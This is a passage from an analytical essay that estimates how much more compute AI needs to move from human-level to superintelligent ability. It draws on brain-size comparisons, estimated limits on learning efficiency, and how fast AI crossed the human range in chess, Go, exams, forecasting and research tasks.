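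If Henrich is right, the 3 to 4 SDs that brain size predicts might be close to the real difference between an individual chimpanzee's brain and an individual human's. The rest of the gap in ability would come from thousands of generations of stored knowledge. That would remove the main reason to think the curve is steep. It would also make the step from chimpanzee to human a poor model for the step from human to superintelligence, because an AI trained on human writing has already gained most of that knowledge.

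Yudkowsky describes this objection and gives several replies. Chimpanzees who could pass skills directly from brain to brain would probably still never understand linear algebra, so culture depends on individual ability. People may also have only begun to benefit from sharing knowledge. They communicate slowly through language, whereas AIs could copy complete skills or run thousands of copies of their best thinker. He concedes that starting to accumulate knowledge at all might matter more than every later improvement, but points out that the printing press brought large gains long after the invention of writing.

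His replies are good reasons to expect further gains, but most of them concern how AIs could work together, so they are weak evidence about how much compute it takes to make a single AI more able. Differences between people are better evidence, because people who share a culture and went to the same schools still differ greatly in ability. Culture can't explain all of that difference, though it may explain some of it, since more able people often seek out more to learn.

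### How far above the brain could AI go?

Comparing humans with other animals can't show whether much improvement on the human brain is possible. Davidson and Houlden try to estimate the room for improvement by listing ways in which human learning falls short of what is physically possible and guessing what multiple of training compute each improvement would be worth.

| Source of improvement | Reasoning | Gain |
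|---|---|---|
| More data for the brain's size | People don't live long enough to train so many synapses fully | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More relevant data | Experts spend at most 8 hours a day on focused learning in their field | 3 to 10 times |
| Better data | Lessons could be far clearer, and could demonstrate superhuman work | 3 to 300 times |
| Fewer physical constraints | Brain signals are slow, and each synapse learns only from what is nearby | 3 to 100 times |
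| Differences between people | One brain could combine the best human gene variants | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning algorithms | Evolution searches blindly, and the genome can hold only about 10^9 bits | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination | AIs could exchange internal signals instead of words | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying all the low figures gives about 4 OOMs, and multiplying all the high figures gives about 14. Davidson and Houlden lower the top of the range to 10 OOMs because 14 seems extremely high to them and because some gains may be counted twice.

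The largest item assumes that brains are undertrained, which follows if the data rule for language models from the previous section applies to synapses. A much smaller network trained on much more data could then match the brain's performance using far less compute. The researcher Tamay Besiroglu calculated the saving at 4.5 OOMs. Shulman accepts a similar argument and thinks early death left animals in general undertrained.

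Even if the rule applies, it is unclear what counts as the brain's data. If hundreds of millions of years of evolution also count as training, the brain might be too small for its data rather than too large. Removing this item would reduce their low estimate from 4 OOMs to 3 and their unadjusted high estimate from 14 to 9.

Differences between people contribute only 0.5 to 1 OOM to the total, a figure that depends on Davidson and Houlden's rate of 30 IQ points per doubling. At the lower rate of 3 SDs per OOM, a gain of 100 points would be equivalent to about 170 times as much compute, rather than 10 times. A lower return on brain size therefore means that more compute is needed to match the other advantages of able people.

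Davidson and Houlden say the estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork and that the distance to the limits remains a massive uncertainty. They also note that gains this large would far exceed any on record. One of the largest past gains they cite is a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) gives the same range of 4 to 10 OOMs, but it takes the range from Davidson and Houlden, so it isn't separate evidence.

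The range of 4 to 10 OOMs is an estimate of how much better than human learning software could become, while the compute gap is how much improvement an AI needs to go from human level to superintelligence. At 6 SDs per OOM, the gap is 1 OOM, a small part of the possible improvement. At Greenblatt's overall rate of about 1.2 SDs per OOM, the gap is 5 OOMs, so software alone might fall short if the low end of the range is right. Developers would then need more computing hardware as well. Forethought estimates that better chips could add about 6 OOMs, and that making more chips could add another 5 without leaving Earth.

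## Testing the estimate against AI's passage through the human range

Brain sizes suggest that each OOM of compute adds 3 to 6 SDs of ability, so getting from the average person to the best should take 1 or 2 OOMs. Developers have now taken AI through that range on many tasks, and how much more compute they needed is a more direct test of the estimate than any comparison of brains.

### From the village idiot to Einstein

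Yudkowsky made the best-known case for a quick crossing of the human range in his essay *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). On a line of intelligence running from a mouse to a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein, he put the two humans almost on top of each other, far beyond the chimpanzee, because all human brains share one design. Most people imagine the four spread out fairly evenly. In Scott Alexander's later illustration of what this could mean for forecasts, an AI that reached mouse level in 2020 and chimpanzee level in 2030 might match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

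Even the steepest estimate from brain size doesn't support the diagram as drawn. At 6 SDs per OOM, the best person is 1 OOM above the average person. A chimpanzee has only about 0.5 OOMs fewer neurons than a person, and a mouse about 3 OOMs fewer, so the upper half of the human range would take up a substantial part of the line.

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* uses performance to argue the opposite. On most tasks, people range from completely unable to world champion. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored 0 and someone scored 100. A 1957 study of laboratories found that the top researchers were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. Both examples include only people already skilled enough to enter the contest or get the job. AI Impacts concedes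 that learning and non-cognitive skills might explain much of the difference.

AI Impacts also looked at how long AI took to cross the human range. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) measures from 1957, when a program had a rating of about 800, typical of a beginner, to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 and passed Garry Kasparov's 2851. It doesn't use Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Kasparov as the endpoint, because winning one match doesn't prove a higher rating. Companion histories by Grace (2020) on Go, Korzekwa (2020) on the video game StarCraft, and AI Impacts on English draughts (2020), diabetic retinopathy (2018) and ImageNet (2020) take the same approach.

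| Task | What AI crossed | Dates | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than anyone | 1957 to 2006 | About 49 |
| English draughts | Beginner to about the best player | About 1956 to 1994 | About 38 |
| Go | Beginner to better than anyone | Before 1987 to 2017 | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner to strong professional | 1998 to 2018 | About 20 |
| Diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease | Just below expert to expert | | About 10 |
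| Labelling ImageNet photographs | Untrained person to trained person | 2012 to 2015 | 3 |

Slow crossings also happen outside games. Software for detecting the eye disease took about ten years to cover just the last part of the range, up to expert level. Software crossed the human range faster on ImageNet, but that range was narrower than the ranges for games. Its lower end was the median score of five untrained people at or around AI Impacts, and its upper end was the score of one practised person.

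These figures are in years, but for chess they can be roughly converted to compute. If computers doubled in speed every two years, they became about 7 OOMs faster over the 49 years, and better search methods added to that. AI Impacts quotes a rating of 1500 for the average player. If the champion is 5 SDs above that, the climb from 800 to 2900 was about 8 SDs, so chess programs gained roughly 1 SD per OOM, or less once the better search methods are counted. The comparison is loose because those programs used their compute to choose moves rather than to learn.

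The way early programs chose moves also explains some of the slowness. As one commenter on Alexander's essay pointed out, they examined every sequence of moves to a fixed depth. Each extra move ahead multiplies the number of positions, so exponential growth in computing produced only a steady increase in depth. Strong human players ignore nearly all of those sequences. A program that learns what to ignore, as later Go programs did, might gain more from each tenfold increase in computing.

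### Why similar brains can differ so much

In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Katja Grace of AI Impacts (2015) argues that similarity between brains does not imply an easy engineering problem. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars of the same design, some of which do hundreds of miles an hour while others barely move. A slow car with a broken fuel tank might take an afternoon to fix, because somebody has already designed a fast car. An amateur can't infer from this how long it would take to speed up a slow car of their own design. Similarly, a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one, but AI did not quickly reach the abilities of a living person after surpassing those of a dead person years ago.

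Grace also argues that the spread of intelligence settles where natural selection removes harmful mutations as fast as new ones appear. That point depends on the mutation rate, the harm each mutation does and the strength of selection, none of which need depend on how hard it is to design a better brain. We would therefore see wide variation whether better brains are easy or hard to design, so the variation is little evidence either way. She allows an exception if the harm from a single mutation closely tracks the difficulty of designing a small improvement.

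This seems decisive against arguing from the similarity of brains alone. It is a weaker objection to the rates derived from brain size, because those attribute only a small part of the variation to size and the rest to mutations and other factors. Mutations distort those rates only if they make brains smaller as well as worse.

Alexander found the game histories convincing but thought mutations left too much unexplained. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), on Slate Star Codex, his earlier blog, he asks why AI spent decades between the average person and Einstein if the distance from a mouse to the average person is so much greater. He considers several answers:

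- Human brains may be so specialised for other work that they play chess very inefficiently, like a child with a powerful computer who can only do sums by building a calculator out of Minecraft blocks. But driving relies on abilities that brains did evolve for, and self-driving cars were also stuck between the worst and best human drivers.
- AI may be far above people at some parts of a task and far below at others, with an average somewhere in the human range. Alexander was surprised that the average fell there so often. A commenter replied that people only stage contests that both sides might win, and nobody races a computer at compiling spreadsheets.
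- The human range may really be enormous. On a made-up scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200.

Alexander thought the last answer fitted the data best, though he found it shocking. It implies that steady progress would take a long time to cross the human range. It also implies that evolution went very far beyond chimpanzees in a short time, so intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists. He compared this to a hydrogen bomb, which is hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding hydrogen. He admitted that the comparison didn't match AI at the time, when every better chess program took a lot of work.

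The essay *Scaling laws vs individual differences* (2022) raises a similar puzzle from machine learning. As developers enlarge a model and its training data, its prediction error, or loss, falls very slowly. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* defines accuracy as the reciprocal of loss and reports that it grows with the 1/20th power of compute, so doubling accuracy takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute. Normal adult brains differ in size by at most a factor of two. If brains followed the same rule and their computing scaled with size, the largest would be only 3.5% more accurate than the smallest, and people should be almost equally able.

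*Scaling laws vs individual differences* offers four possible explanations, each of which implies something different about the compute gap.

| Explanation | What it would mean for AI |
|---|---|
| Near human level, a tiny fall in loss is enough to solve many more tasks | AI should also gain a lot from each OOM there |
| Differences between people are small, and look large because we test what people differ on | The human range is short, but so is the step from average to best |
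| Harmful mutations hold everyone back, perhaps by making neurons noisier | A machine with a brain's computing and no such faults could already be far above any person |
| Able people have better-wired brains that gain more from the same size | Better algorithms matter more than hardware |

Its author favours a mixture of the first and third, with a little of the second. Commenters added differences in what children enjoy thinking about and in biological settings such as how fast synapses change. One compared people to AI models trained with random settings on faulty chips. The effect of size would still appear in averages over many models, as it does in averages for species, but would be hard to see when comparing any two. AI developers can train the same design at several sizes without those faults, so measurements on AI avoid much of the problem.

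### SDs per OOM on exams and contests

Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research estimates the rate from tests that both people and AI models have taken. He converts each model's percentile among human test-takers into SDs on a bell curve, then subtracts. GPT-4 beat its predecessor GPT-3.5 by these amounts:

| Exam | Gain in SDs |
|---|---|
| SAT reading and mathematics (university admission) | 0.5 |
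| GRE quantitative (graduate school admission) | 1.0 |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 1.2 |
| GRE verbal | 1.4 |
| AP calculus (advanced school mathematics) | 1.9 |

The average is 1.2 SDs. Greenblatt thinks GPT-4 had 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute, which gives 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per OOM. He finds the same pattern in OpenAI's later models. From o1-preview to o1, and again from o1 to o3, performance improved by about 1 SD on programming contests and on AIME, a school mathematics competition. OpenAI said o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and he guesses the step from o1-preview to o1 was about as large.

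Go gives a higher figure. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself, went from about the level of the 1,000th best human to somewhat above the best. Greenblatt puts that at 1.9 SDs for a little under three times the compute, or about 4 SDs per OOM. But progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast, and the final version was larger and seems to have needed more compute to reach the same levels. He settles on 2 to 4 SDs per OOM, and perhaps 1 if the program isn't allowed to search ahead while playing.

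He also suspects that a fixed number of SDs per OOM is too optimistic near the top of the human range. He suggests instead that each OOM improves an AI's rank among professionals 20-fold. In a profession of 2 million people, someone 3 SDs above the median ranks about 2,700th, and someone 5 SDs above is narrowly the best. Going from the first to the second takes 1.7 OOMs at 1.2 SDs per OOM, but 2.6 OOMs at a 20-fold gain in rank per OOM. He prefers to use SDs for AIs that are better than the best person, because he thinks the best Go program that developers could train with 10^25 FLOP would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths, and a 20-fold gain in rank per OOM is too slow to explain that.

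The 2026 LessWrong post that compared AI test curves with IQ questions gives a higher guess of about 50 IQ points per OOM. It assumes that effective compute grows by about 1 OOM a year, so AI should gain about 50 points a year. Maxim Lott's TrackingAI project gives AI models an IQ test that is meant to be absent from their training data. Their scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in the first half of 2026, whereas a gain of 50 points a year would have taken them to about 200. Under the same assumption about compute growth, the measured gain of 15 to 20 points a year is 1 to 1.3 SDs per OOM, which agrees with Greenblatt's figure.

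The post treats that lower figure as an underestimate because AI's skills are uneven. Suppose a test covers ten skills, and an AI goes from failing to passing each one over 1 OOM, but the starting points are spread over 3 OOMs. Its total score then takes 4 OOMs to rise from minimum to maximum. Superintelligence has to cover nearly all cognitive work, so the slower rise of the total score is probably a better guide to the compute gap than the faster rise on any one skill.

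If a test's questions leaked into the training data, a larger model may have memorized more of the answers, which would make the gain per OOM look too big. People who take the LSAT or GRE are already an able group, so 1 SD among them is probably smaller than 1 SD in the whole population, which also inflates the rate. The gap in effective compute between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is uncertain too. If it was 2 OOMs rather than 1, the rate from exams would halve. None of these corrections would bring the exam results closer to the 3 to 6 SDs per OOM estimated from brains.

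### Are recent crossings faster?

Measured in years, AI moved through the human range much faster in mathematics than in chess. In 2023, GPT-4 scored near the middle of the students who took the AP calculus exam. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) notes that by late 2026 AI was solving extremely complex open problems in mathematics at a remarkable rate. Chess programs took decades to cover a comparable distance.

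Effective compute has grown much faster too. Greenblatt puts the recent rate at about 15-fold, or 1.2 OOMs, a year, so the climb in mathematics took about 4 OOMs. If the average calculus student is around 5 SDs below the best mathematicians, AI gained a little over 1 SD per OOM, about the same as on exams. Kaplan credits algorithms, rather than training hardware, with most of the recent gains.

On ForecastBench, a benchmark of predictions about real events, the best language models had overtaken the median member of the public by October 2025 but still trailed superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the remaining gap had probably closed.

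If superforecasters are the top 2% of forecasters, they are about 2 SDs above the median. AI seems to have covered that distance in one to two years, while effective compute grew by 1.2 to 2.4 OOMs, which is again 1 to 2 SDs per OOM. The faster crossings therefore seem to come mostly from faster growth in effective compute, with at most a modest increase in the SDs gained per OOM.

AI research itself may be an exception. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 24 human experts and 20 AI models open-ended research problems. Each person or model designed experiments and interpreted the results, and the same coding agent ran the experiments for all of them. Efficiency was measured by how much compute the experiments needed to match the best human attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that attempt (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of the leading models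 doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and about every 3 months after that.

The experts cover little of the human range. There were about three per task, and the best of three people is on average less than 1 SD above the group's mean. The tenfold difference between researchers in the 1957 study gives a rough idea of a wider range, if output and efficiency vary by similar amounts. At Greenblatt's rate, the time models would take to become ten times as efficient is about 4.6 OOMs at the older pace (almost four years) and 1 OOM at the newer pace (10 months). If a tenfold difference is 2 to 3 SDs among researchers, the gain has risen from about half an SD per OOM to 2 or 3 SDs per OOM, close to the lower estimates from brains.

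There are two reasons to doubt that rise. Effective compute may have grown faster in 2026 than Greenblatt's figure from 2025, which would lower the new rate. Jaffe and Sherburn also found a change of pace only in how efficiently the models reached their final scores, not in the scores themselves. Still, the rise is roughly what Greenblatt predicted, since he expects returns for AI to move towards those for brains, at least once AI is well beyond human level.

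Designing experiments is also only one part of research, and AI is weaker at some of the others. Hall and Myers found that the newest models design studies better than the published work of a leading political scientist, but mostly fail to choose better questions. In August 2026, Anthropic tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The models were right about 60% of the time, compared with 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes that it can't, based on early evidence from Epoch AI's InnovationEval. An AI can thus be better than the best experts at designing experiments while it is still worse than ordinary researchers at deciding which ones are worth running, so AI takes longer to pass through the human range in research as a whole than in any one part of it.
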